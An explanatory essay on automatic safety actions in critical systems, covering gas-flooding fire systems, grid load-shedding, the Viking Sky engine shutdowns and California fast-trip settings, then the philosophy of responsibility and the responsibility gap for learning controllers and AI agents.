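# Responsibility and Record-Keeping for Automatic Safety Actions in Critical Systems

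## What an automatic safety action is

An automatic safety action is an intervention that a machine starts by itself to prevent or limit harm. Circuit breakers disconnect a power line struck by lightning, valves shut off the fuel to an overheating furnace, and fire systems release gas into burning rooms. Factories, ships, power networks and aircraft have relied on such machines for decades, mostly because danger can develop faster than a person can respond. Occasionally the action causes harm or fails to happen when it should. Someone then has to work out what the machine did and who is responsible, which depends on how the machine works and who decided beforehand how it would behave.

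### Two examples

A gas-flooding fire system protects a closed space, such as a ship's engine room or a computer server hall, by sealing it and filling it with a gas that stops the burning. Carbon dioxide is a common choice, and it can kill anyone still inside. *Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2020), guidance from the FIA, a British fire-industry association, describes the usual sequence on land. When one detector goes off, a first alarm sounds. The system waits for a second detector to go off before it continues, because a single detector may be wrong. A different alarm then sounds, and a countdown of up to 30 seconds begins before the gas is released. During the countdown, people leave, dampers close off the air ducts, and vents open to relieve the pressure. Anyone slow to get out can stop the countdown by pressing a hold button, and it restarts when they let go.

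On ships, by contrast, carbon dioxide fire-extinguishing systems may not release gas automatically unless the state whose flag the ship flies permits it, under the International Maritime Organization's *FSS-Code (Fire Safety Systems Code)*. Without that permission, a crew member has to release the gas, and only the warning is automatic (opening the door of the release cabinet can trigger it). The alarm must sound for at least 20 seconds before the release. A ship that protects its machinery spaces with carbon dioxide must carry enough to fill roughly 40% of the largest one.

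The other example is the protection system on a power network. At 4:52 pm on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning caused a fault on one transmission circuit in Britain, and two large power sources and many small generators dropped off the network almost together. An alternating-current network holds its frequency only while generation matches demand. Because generation was now too low, the frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. This disconnection scheme had not operated for eleven years, according to MacIver's *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (2021). One can argue that the relays saved the whole system from collapse to the detriment of the people they disconnected, as does *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, a commentary from the British energy research centre UKERC.

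Other schemes reroute power as well as cutting it. NERC's *“Remedial Action Scheme” Definition Development* (2014), from the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects predetermined conditions and automatically corrects them, for instance by tripping generators, disconnecting customers or reconfiguring the network. Simple load-shedding relays like the British ones fall under separate standards. The document treats an action as automatic when a control-room engineer arms a scheme that then waits for its conditions to occur. An action is not automatic if the engineer starts the sequence and the machine carries it out, because the engineer made the decision.

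### From sensor to actuator

All these machines contain the same chain of parts. A sensor measures something, decision logic compares the measurement with a rule, and an actuator moves a valve, damper or breaker accordingly. In a fire system, the chain runs from the detectors through a control panel to an electrically operated head on the gas cylinders. On a power line, it runs from voltage and current sensors through a relay to the coil that opens the breaker. NERC also counts batteries and communication links as parts of the protection system, since the chain doesn't work without them.

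A failure anywhere in the chain can prevent the action, and from outside these failures can look the same. Actuators are frequently the least reliable part of the process, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE) for sites that handle dangerous chemicals. Sensor errors can be harder to notice. Some level gauges, for example, calculate the level from back pressure, so a change in the liquid's density shows up as a change in level. Designers often fit three sensors and have the logic act when two of them agree. The US nuclear regulator, NRC (1999), quotes a 1971 engineering standard in which a protective function runs from sensing to the completion of the action. By that definition, a panel that sends the right signal to a stuck valve has not performed its function.

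A trip is an automatic shutdown or disconnection when a measured value crosses a limit. An interlock blocks or forces an action unless a safety condition holds. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, investigated an accident at a vault where an interlock allowed carbon dioxide to flow only when the door was shut. The gas release handle was inside the vault. Pulling it with the door open sounded the alarm, and the gas began to flow once the door closed.

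A trip's set point is the limit at which it acts. Bialek (2019) records that during the British power cut, sixty commuter trains shut themselves down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, although their operating company maintained that they should have kept running down to 48.5. The frequency bottomed out at 48.8, so a set point of 48.5 would have kept all sixty running. A dip lasting milliseconds was enough to trigger the software on the Siemens-built trains, according to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset*.

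A trip is meant to leave the equipment in a safe state, a condition in which the danger cannot develop further. Often removing energy is enough, and engineers can then build the actuator to move to the safe position whenever it loses power or signal. For example, a spring can close a valve when the compressed air holding it open fails. Other safe states, such as one that depends on emergency cooling, need a supply that keeps working. A gas flooding system that released its gas at every power failure would endanger people for no reason, so American fire codes require its control panel to switch from mains to battery without a release. On 28 July 1998, a panel at a US government laboratory in Idaho released the gas without a warning alarm as workers opened the last circuit breaker before maintenance. Of the thirteen people working on the job, one died and three others went to hospital, according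 to the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation* (1999).

A safe state may protect equipment rather than people. The British trains shut down to protect their onboard electronics, according to the official interim report that Resilience First (2019) reproduces. The passengers had emergency lighting and fan-only ventilation.

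### Reset and bypass

Many systems hold their action until a person deliberately resets them. HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification, whereas interlocks by their nature release as soon as the required condition is met again. Design requirements for a reactor protection system, in a document that the NRC publishes, are stricter. An action once begun must go to completion, and the operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal operation. A manual reset gives someone the chance to find out what happened before the equipment restarts. For example, if a heater trips because a vessel is too hot, the temperature eventually drops back below the set point. A self-resetting trip would then switch the heater on again with the original fault still in place, and this could happen repeatedly.

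An automatic safety action can be disruptive, though. The British electricity network was back at 50 hertz within about five minutes, and drivers restarted about half of the sixty trains within ten minutes. The rest had to wait for a technician with a laptop. Bialek counts 371 cancelled trains and two major London stations closed for several hours on a Friday evening.

A bypass deliberately disables a safety function, usually temporarily. Technicians need bypasses for tasks such as testing a sensor without stopping the plant. HSE expects operating procedures to cover who may authorise a bypass, how staff record and review it, and how they restore the function. Other bypasses are less controlled. Owners who fear an unwanted gas release sometimes switch the fire system to "Manual Only", and the FIA guidance warns that they may leave it in that mode when the building is empty and nobody is there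 to release the gas by hand.

### Four kinds of machine

The chain is the same in every machine, but in some machines people settle much more of the decision logic in advance.

Engineers decide nearly everything about how a fixed relay or interlock will act in advance. They choose the quantity to measure, the set point, any delay, and the breaker or valve that moves. At the moment of action, the only open question is whether the measured value has crossed the limit. Anyone with the settings and a record of the measurement can work out what the device should have done.

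A programmed safety controller is a computer running rules that engineers wrote. It can combine many inputs and select among several responses, so at the moment of action it only determines which rule applies. Being able to read the rules does not make the whole device predictable. The Idaho fire panel contained a microprocessor, and staff had cut the building's mains supply ten times in the previous sixteen months without any release of gas.

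A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. Its maker chooses the data, the training goal and the range of permitted outputs, and the training produces numerical weights that turn sensor readings into an action. If nobody changes the weights afterwards, the response to any given reading is also, in a sense, fixed in advance, but nobody wrote it down, and nobody has checked it for most combinations of readings. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. The agencies warn that such models can lose accuracy as the process around them changes. HSE still treats any learning system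 in direct control of a process as novel, to be used only after an adequate risk assessment.

An AI agent is software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions of its own. People give it a goal, a set of tools and some limits. The agent then chooses what to do at the time, and may choose a sequence of actions that no engineer had listed. Many agents run on large language models, which usually have some randomness built in, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. In December 2025, CISA and its partners concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, and advised operating organisations to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools to manage grid operations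 and to support operators in real time. Software that supports an operator has a much smaller role than software that acts alone, but it is still used in the control room.

One installation may well contain several of these machines. For example, a learned model can adjust a process while a programmed controller keeps it within bounds and a plain relay backs up both. The agencies recommend a similar arrangement, in which a failsafe returns any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control.

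### How fast the action must come

Since 1976, protective relays on transmission lines have been able to operate within a few milliseconds. The breaker then needs around two cycles of the current, or 40 milliseconds on a 50-hertz network, to interrupt it (both times are from IET, 2022). The line is dead in about a twentieth of a second, much faster than a person can react, so nobody can approve the action as it happens.

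The British load-shedding came within 80 seconds of the lightning strike, according to Networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?*. The falling frequency was disconnecting more generators from the network, so a person on duty would have had to recognise the problem, decide how much demand to drop and choose whose supply to cut before the next generator disconnected.

Fire systems work in tens of seconds, and large spaces take longer. On a ship's vehicle deck, the international code allows ten minutes for two thirds of the carbon dioxide to enter. Isolating part of a chemical plant can also take minutes, because big valves have to close and machinery has to run down. There is often time for a person to approve actions this slow, so the case for automating them depends more on reliability than on speed. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system a person fails to take the correct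 action about one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. But automation can be expensive. NRC's *Item B-17*, an assessment of safety-related operator actions at nuclear plants, estimated that the equipment and installation needed to replace manual controls with automatic ones would cost $53.7 million.

When people cannot approve an action as it happens, they have to approve it earlier, by agreeing on the set point, the logic and the delay. The FIA guidance calls for a written account of which signal causes which effect, with reasons, that everyone with a stake in the building has accepted.

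### The parties and what they control

The same six parties turn up in nearly every case.

- The maker designs and supplies the machine or its software. It controls the logic, the behaviour on failure and, for a learned controller, usually the training.
- The installer fits the machine to the site and controls the placing of sensors, the wiring, the settings as entered and the acceptance tests.
- The operating organisation runs the plant, ship, network or aircraft. It decides what to buy, how often to test and repair it, who may bypass it, and how many people to put on watch.
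- The person on duty can usually arm, hold, reset or manually start an action, but seldom has authority over the set points.
- The regulator controls which actions may be automatic at all, what warning must come first, and sometimes whether a particular system may enter service.
- The people affected, such as passengers, electricity customers or workers in the room, normally control nothing except how quickly they leave, and for that they depend on the alarm.

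Real arrangements divide these roles further. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a North American grid standard, requires the owner of a scheme to submit its design to a reliability coordinator, which oversees the wider network. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service. A separate planning coordinator re-evaluates the scheme at least every five years. If the scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, the owner normally has 120 days to take part in analysing whether the conditions properly triggered it and whether it responded as designed.

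In Idaho the division was less clear. Two private testing bodies, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, had approved the maker's panel. The installation subcontractor and the operating company, Lockheed Martin Idaho Technologies, had each run acceptance tests. None of these checks revealed the defect. The company concluded in its review that the panel's design was the cause and that its own staff had followed the applicable procedures. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it supported it with tests of the panel and sent the results to the testing bodies. In a report a year earlier, a government investigation board had listed 22 matters for the company and the local Department of Energy office to answer, including exactly how the gas was released.

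## When a protective action counts as wrong

An automatic safety action can turn out in four ways. The danger may be real and the machine deals with it. The danger may be absent and the machine acts anyway, which is a spurious action. The danger may be real and the machine fails to act, which is a missed action. Or the machine acts against a real danger and the action itself hurts someone. (A machine that stays idle when nothing is wrong is also working correctly, but nobody investigates it.)

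In August 2019, British relays cut off 1.1 million customers. The action was necessary, but it harmed people. The sixty trains that stopped automatically that afternoon are harder to classify. Their sensors correctly detected a low frequency, but if the trains could have run safely at that frequency, as their operating company maintained, they did not need protection. Whether an action counts as spurious depends on whether the danger is defined as the condition the sensor detects or as an actual threat to the equipment.

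These judgments are also made in hindsight. The machine's designer has only a probability to work with, so a good rule can trigger a spurious action, and a bad rule can trigger a needed one by luck.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that, given the sensor readings, the probability of danger is p. Let L be the loss that acting would avert if the danger is real, and C the cost of acting needlessly. Doing nothing has an expected loss of p·L. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C, since the action is wasted only when the danger is absent. A designer who wants the smallest expected loss should make the machine act when

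p·L > (1 − p)·C

Adding p·C to both sides gives p·(C + L) > C, so the threshold probability is

p* = C / (C + L)

If L is 99 and C is 1, the threshold is 1%. Now take 100 occasions on which the probability of danger is 5%. The machine acts every time, and about 95 of the actions prove unneeded, for a total loss of 95. Doing nothing would have led to a loss of 5 × 99 = 495. All 95 unneeded actions followed the rule, and a designer who raised the set point to eliminate them would make the total loss about five times larger.

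One spurious action is therefore weak evidence that the set point was wrong, though a long run of them can be stronger evidence. If the designer assumed a 5% probability that an action would be needed, and only one in a thousand was, the real probability was probably nearer 0.1% and the machine was too sensitive.

The formula so far ignores the harm that a needed action can do. If that harm, H, is subtracted from the loss averted, L, the machine should act when p·(L − H) > (1 − p)·C. When H is greater than L, the left side is negative, and the machine should not act even if danger is certain. This is true of a gas-flooding system that protects machinery whenever people are in the room and cannot get out. The alarm and countdown are meant to bring H close to zero by giving people time to leave before the gas arrives.

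All this requires comparing unlike harms, such as a wrecked engine, a death and an evening without electricity. Anyone who picks a set point has made such a comparison, perhaps without recording it, and a court may later have to decide whether the choice was negligent.

### Voting between sensors

Designers face the same trade-off when they decide how many sensors must agree. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each one misses 1% of dangers and gives one false signal every ten years on average, lasting an hour.

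| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 0.1 a year |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | 0.2 a year |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | one in about 440,000 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | one in about 150,000 years |

Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of dangers. If either sensor can trip the machine, a danger gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), but a false signal from either one causes a trip. If both must agree, a single miss blocks the action, so about 2% of dangers get through (1 − 0.99²), but a false trip requires two false signals to overlap. Overlap is more likely when faults last longer. If a broken sensor sends a false signal for a month before anyone repairs it, the system that requires agreement trips falsely about once in 600 years.

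With L at 99, C at 1 and one real danger every ten years, the expected loss is 0.201 a year if either sensor can trip and 0.197 if both must agree. The totals are almost identical, but they fall on different people, because nearly all the loss comes from needless trips in the first arrangement and from missed dangers in the second. Whoever chooses the voting rule decides, for example, whether train passengers face more cancellations or a higher risk of fire. A third sensor, which the operating organisation has to buy and maintain, cuts the expected loss to about 0.003. This helps explain why designers so often fit three.

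The table's figure for the either-can-trip system assumes that the two sensors miss dangers independently. If one miss in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, such as the same calibration error, the system misses about 0.11% of dangers, eleven times the figure in the table.

### The gas release in Idaho

Any one of 14 heat detectors in the Idaho laboratory's fire system could trigger the release of carbon dioxide, and nobody could stop the sequence once it had begun, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998). People therefore had to get out before the gas was released. A 30-second delay in the panel's software and a 25-second mechanical delay in the gas pipework were supposed to give them about 55 seconds of warning.

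No detector had signalled a fire before the release that killed a worker in 1998. Opening the circuit breaker disturbed the panel's power supply, and the panel energised the release valves without going through its normal program. The mechanical delay apparently held the gas back, but no alarm sounded, so the thirteen workers didn't know they had 25 seconds to leave. The original drawings included pressure switches that could have set off the alarm as soon as gas entered the pipework, but these were deleted in 1971 and the 1997 upgrade did not restore them. Carbon dioxide reached about 50% of the air in the building, by the board's estimate, and even the 30% needed to put out a fire is lethal.

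This was a spurious action, but no choice of set point or voting would have prevented it, because the fault bypassed the detectors. People could still choose whether the system was able to release gas during the work. The system protected electrical equipment, so with thirteen people under the nozzles and no dependable warning, H was far greater than L. At the briefing before the job, an operator asked whether they should remove the control heads from the gas bottles. He was told that disabling the panel in software would prevent any discharge. The panel's maker, Notifier, later told the board that a software disable did not sufficiently protect people in the hazardous area.

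The board concluded that safety rules required a physical lockout, which could have prevented the accident. In the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Supplemental Response to the Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1999), the operating company replied that neither workplace regulations nor fire codes required a lockout, because nobody was working on the gas system itself and the staff knew how it operated.

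The company also pointed to the ten earlier power cuts without a release, but they are weak evidence when lives are at stake. If each cut had a one in five chance of releasing the gas, ten in a row would still pass without a release about 11% of the time. The site had also had a warning in 1978, when a steam leak set off the gas system. A 1982 procedure called for physical isolation, but the people planning the 1998 job did not use it. The company may be right that its staff could not have known about the defect in the panel, but they didn't need to know about it to see that a physical lockout was safer than a software one.

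### The engines of the Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,374 people aboard after its engines shut down automatically. The main account is *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA).

Four diesel generators supplied the ship's electricity, including the power for its propellers, and each drew lubricating oil from a tank beneath it. When the oil pressure in an engine fell, the protection system first sounded an alarm, then reduced the engine's load, and finally stopped the engine to save it from damage. A four-second delay kept brief dips in pressure from causing shutdowns. The rules of Lloyd's Register, the classification society that approved the ship's design, required this kind of automatic shutdown.

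One generator was out of service that day, and the oil was low in the tanks of the other three. As the ship rolled and pitched, the oil intakes sucked in air. Two generators stopped at 13:45. The crew restarted one of them 11 minutes later, but by 13:59 all three had stopped, and the ship drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots. The crew took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors working, and by then the ship was within its own length of running aground.

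The shutdowns were needed to protect the engines, because the oil pressure really had collapsed. They may also have helped to save the ship, since the crew got one generator running again at 14:22 and could not have done so if low oil pressure had wrecked it. But the shutdowns also took away propulsion and steering when the people aboard most needed them.

Stopping one of a ship's four engines in harbour does little harm, but stopping the last one near rocks in a storm endangers everyone aboard. The protection system applied the same pressure limit and the same four seconds in both situations. A designer could make the limit depend on the circumstances or let an officer suspend the shutdown, but an officer who guessed wrong might destroy the only engine left. Having several engines should make the loss of one tolerable, but their failures weren't independent because the oil was low in every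 tank.

False alarms had also made the real ones less useful. Low-oil alarms sounded several times that morning, and the engineers acknowledged them without adding oil. NSIA found that the crew had lost confidence in the remote gauges, whose readings differed from hand measurements. About 150 alarms sounded during one four-hour watch. Of these, 88 were tank warnings that cleared within two minutes and probably came from a temporary sensor fault. The harm from a false alarm includes any later warning that people ignore because of it, so designers who count only the immediate nuisance will set C too low.

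The resets also caused trouble. The engineers had to clear the shutdown alarm at the engine and again in the control room. A few of their attempts to restart and connect the engines failed because they did the steps in the wrong order. Once the propellers were turning again, an electrician stood by to reset the motors' overspeed trips, which could operate whenever a propeller came out of the water.

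NSIA concluded that the design of the ship's oil tanks broke an international rule requiring engines to keep working while a ship rolls 22.5 degrees and pitches 7.5. The ship was rolling only about 10 degrees when the first engine stopped. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* maintains that the design complied. Both bodies agree that the tanks held too little oil.

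### Fast-trip settings in California

California power companies have accepted more outages to prevent wildfires. A branch that falls on a power line can start a fire, so the companies use "fast trip" settings, which make protective devices more sensitive and cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault. *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, a guide from the state's utility regulator, the CPUC, notes that the companies cannot warn of these outages in advance.

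Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) tried the settings on 11,500 miles of line in 2021 and reported 80% fewer ignitions on those lines than the average of the previous three years (PG&E, 2022). The programme has since grown to 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers, by PG&E's count. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) lists 57 reportable ignitions in high fire-threat districts in 2025, about 58% fewer than in the years before the full programme.

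These are the company's own before-and-after comparisons. Weather varies from year to year, and PG&E also buried some lines and switched others off ahead of dangerous winds, so the settings don't account for the whole reduction. Still, the reduction was large in the first season and has lasted several years, which would be surprising if the settings had no effect.

Fast-trip settings also cause outages. RCRC (2022), an association of rural counties, counted roughly 600 fast-trip outages affecting about 650,000 customers in 2021. In the first eight months of 2022, there were 1,413, affecting more than 1.27 million customers. The average outage in 2025 lasted 137 minutes per affected customer.

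If 57 ignitions a year is 58% below the old level, the old level was about 136, so there were about 79 fewer. There were 1,413 outages in eight months of 2022, which gives roughly one prevented ignition for every eighteen outages. This ratio is only a guide, because the figures come from different years and other measures contributed to the drop, but it is close to the 5% in the worked example. Most of these outages probably prevented no fire, but the settings could still be worth having because a single wildfire can do so much damage.

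PG&E also moves the threshold as L changes. Its staff assess the wildfire risk on more than 1,000 circuits every day and turn on the sensitive settings when the risk is high. YubaNet's *PG&E reverts settings on fast trip feature* (2021) reported that the company restored the ordinary settings after rain in November 2021 and admitted to customers that the sensitive ones had caused more frequent and longer outages.

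C is harder to estimate. In 2021 Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news outlet, reported concerns about older people and others who need electricity for medical equipment. The regulator's president called PG&E's handling of the settings "extremely concerning". Three years later Energy Safety (2024), the state office that reviews wildfire plans, still listed the settings' effects on safety among 15 areas in which PG&E had to show progress. The company supplied customers with more than 3,700 batteries in 2025, which makes an outage less harmful for those who received one.

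The companies largely choose these settings themselves. In July 2022, a group of local energy suppliers and rural counties asked the regulator for rules on the settings, and all three large utilities opposed the request. CPUC's *SED Monthly Performance Report* (2026) describes the regulator's formal guidance as still limited, so set points get much lighter review here than in some other industries.

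### Harming some to protect others

The people a protective action puts at risk are often not the people it benefits. The system that exposed the Idaho workers to lethal gas was there to protect electrical equipment. In California the two groups overlap, since people in fire-prone areas both lose power and are protected from fires, but an outage is much more dangerous for someone who depends on a breathing machine than for a neighbour who doesn't.

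The threshold formula adds up everyone's losses without regard to who suffers them. Many moral philosophers object to this. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who could not be moved. Foot thought this would be wrong, because the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. Yet she thought it would be permissible for the driver of a runaway tram to steer away from five people and towards one, since the driver would kill someone either way.

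Flooding an occupied room with carbon dioxide resembles the hospital case, because it introduces a new lethal threat. Closing a fire door on someone is less clear. The fire already exists, and the door only stops it from spreading. But the person behind the door might have walked out, and whoever closed it took that chance away. There is no settled principle for a designer to apply. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1985 that a bystander may divert a runaway tram towards one person to save five, but she changed her mind in 2008.

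Whether a protective action counts as wrong may depend on when the rule behind it was set. Suppose a flood will sink a ship and drown all 100 people aboard unless a door closes at once, and closing it will trap and kill one of them. If everyone is equally likely to be trapped, a rule that closes the door cuts each person's risk of death from 100% to 1%. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree to the rule in advance, including the person it eventually kills. But an officer deciding at the door faces a particular person who has every reason to object.

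This argument weakens when people are not equally exposed, because a rule that saves lives overall can still make some people worse off. Suppose instead that leaving the door open has only a 5% chance of sinking the ship, and that the person trapped will always be one of ten engine-room crew. Closing the door reduces the expected deaths from five to one, but it raises each crew member's risk from 5% to 10% while everyone else's falls to zero.

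The delay doesn't make the designer less responsible for a foreseeable death. In one respect it makes the designer's position worse, because an officer has seconds to act and may be excused for missing a better option, while a designer has months to add an alarm, a sensor in the doorway or a way to open the door from inside. A fixed rule may save more people, since officers can hesitate when they see someone running towards the door but can't see the others whom the open door endangers. That is a good reason to automate the door, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a way to open it from inside.

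The passage of time therefore matters mainly because of how people used it. In Idaho, the accident happened 27 years after the pressure switches were deleted, which was long enough for someone to install them. The workers could have accepted the remaining risk only if they had known about it, but they entered the building after being assured that the gas could not discharge.

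## Responsibility, accountability and the claim that nobody is to blame

The question of who was responsible for the gas release in Idaho can mean several things. The fire panel caused the release, the people who planned the job were supposed to keep the workers safe, and the operating company had to explain itself to a government board. Each is a reasonable answer to a different version of the question. Much of the dispute over whether anyone is to blame when a learning machine does harm comes from confusing these versions.

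### Five senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" in 1968. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a University of York white paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, adapts four of them for safety engineers: causal, role, moral and legal. Accountability, which scholars of government have studied most closely, is a fifth sense.

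A hypothetical cargo ship has a pump room below the waterline. If water rises in the room, an interlock sounds an alarm for 30 seconds and then closes and locks the only door. During a routine test, the chief engineer finds that the alarm is dead and asks the company for a new one. A superintendent ashore, who wants the ship to sail on time, replies falsely that a contractor has already replaced it. Two days later a pipe bursts and the door closes without warning. The ship survives, but a technician inside the room drowns.

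Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The burst pipe, the interlock, the dead alarm and the superintendent's lie all have it. It implies no criticism, so objects such as the pipe can have it.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The chief engineer had the job of testing the alarm and did it properly. A person's role can therefore be closely connected with a death even though they did nothing wrong.

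Moral blame falls on the superintendent, who knew the alarm was not working and could have told the truth. Ryan and colleagues prefer a milder idea, answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can fairly ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on how good their reasons are. The chief engineer is answerable for trusting the superintendent's message and has a reasonably good answer. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) tied moral responsibility to praise and blame in *What's my role?*, but later decided that this was too condemnatory for safety work, which depends on people reporting mistakes without fear.

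*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspector. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose the ship's captain took command that morning and knew nothing about the alarm. The captain must still explain the death to investigators from the state whose flag the ship flies, and may lose the command. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but whose findings lead others to act. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A company that publishes its alarm tests is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can question it about them.

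Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Depending on the country's compensation rules, the ship's owner may have to pay the technician's family even if nobody in the owner's office knew of the alarm.

The interlock, the chief engineer, the superintendent, the captain and the owner are each responsible in a different sense. Paying doesn't show that the owner did wrong, and the captain still has to explain even though the superintendent lied.

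### The responsibility-gap argument

The superintendent makes the pump-room case easy, because there is somebody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines there is often nobody. His argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
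3. So nobody is to blame for the harm it does.

Another premise of the argument is that the machine itself cannot be to blame, which few people dispute. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a machine-learning model asked to explain an action could at best give a history of its causes. Newer AI agents can produce text that reads like a justification, but they still lose nothing if the justification is bad.

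Matthias begins with ordinary machines. Because the manual describes what the machine will do, an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle exploded, its maker is.

Matthias then imagines a lift that keeps learning from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. A machine that learns by trial and error will make errors, so its designer has to permit some. Matthias thinks human supervision doesn't solve the problem either when the machine is too fast to follow or has better information than its supervisor.

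The second premise fails for a fixed interlock. Engineers wrote its rule, and anyone who reads the rule can see that the pump-room door will close on a person who gets no warning. Matthias's further claim that errors in a conventional program are always the programmer's is too strong, because people can fail to foresee what a machine will do even when they wrote all its rules. The Idaho panel released its gas without going through its normal program, though two testing bodies had approved the panel.

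The premise is harder to assess for a learned controller. Suppose the owner replaces the interlock with a controller that was trained on recordings of floods and drills and uses camera images to determine when to close the door. One night it misclassifies steam as rising water and shuts the door on a technician after five seconds. If the maker froze the controller's weights before delivery, it can't use the lift maker's excuse, because it could have tested the controller on thousands of scenes and can replay the fatal one. But the maker could not have worked out from the weights how the controller would respond to an untested scene.

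The argument works only if "foresee" means the same thing in both premises. If it means predicting that the door would close wrongly on that particular night, the second premise is true but the first is false, because almost nobody would then be to blame for any accident. Nobody can predict the day on which an ordinary relay will trip falsely, and a drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian they will hit. If it means knowing that the controller will sometimes close the door wrongly, and roughly how often, the first premise is plausible but the second is often false, because testing can measure the rate.

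Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote because a success rate doesn't guarantee against errors. Designers of fixed machines don't have that guarantee either. They choose set points and voting rules by estimating how often the machine will be wrong, and people hold them responsible for those choices. His argument is much stronger when a machine fails in a way that nobody had thought to test for, because then nobody knew even the rate.

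### Choosing to deploy the machine

Whoever decided to put the learned controller in charge of the door can deserve blame for that decision. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, as can a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. On this view, not knowing what a machine will do is a poor excuse for someone who knew it was unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider the case against developers more controversial, since developers have less say in managerial decisions.

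In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm, or designers, makers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

Two hypothetical shipowners install the learned controller. The first runs it alongside the old interlock for a year before connecting it to the door, studies every disagreement between the two systems, and fits a release handle inside the room. The second connects it after reading only the brochure. Later, the same wrongful closing kills a technician on each ship. On the first ship, the release handle jams despite regular maintenance. Neither owner foresaw the closing, but the second seems much more to blame. The difference must come from how they decided to use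 the controller.

This also helps with actions that are too fast for anyone to approve. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would let AI balance loads on a power network within milliseconds without human involvement, if it has safety limits and a fallback. Whoever sets those limits has control over the outcome, even though they exercise it months earlier.

Matthias concedes that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. A defender of the gap could also point out that taking a small risk is much less serious than killing someone. If the learned door has a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody in a year, an owner who installs it carefully may have done nothing wrong.

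By contrast, a maker that supplies 10,000 ships should expect about one death a year, and over ten years at least one is almost certain. It can foresee these deaths, although it can't know who will die. Whether it is to blame then depends on how many people the doors save and what a safer design would cost.

The careful owner's accident may be nobody's fault, but Matthias needs another reason to call it a responsibility gap, because he accepts that accidents with ordinary machines can also be nobody's fault. If a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, he would blame nobody and let society bear the cost.

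### Accepting responsibility in advance

If an operator accepts responsibility for an ordinary machine by running it, perhaps someone could also accept responsibility for one that learns. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a military commander accept, in advance, blame and punishment for any harm autonomous weapons do under her command. Similarly, a shipowner could sign a statement before the ship sails, accepting responsibility for every closing of the pump-room door.

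The proposal doesn't require anyone to foresee each action. People who guarantee a friend's loan don't know whether the friend will repay it, but they know what they are agreeing to, and the lender knows whom to ask for the money. An owner also has a strong reason to examine the controller before signing.

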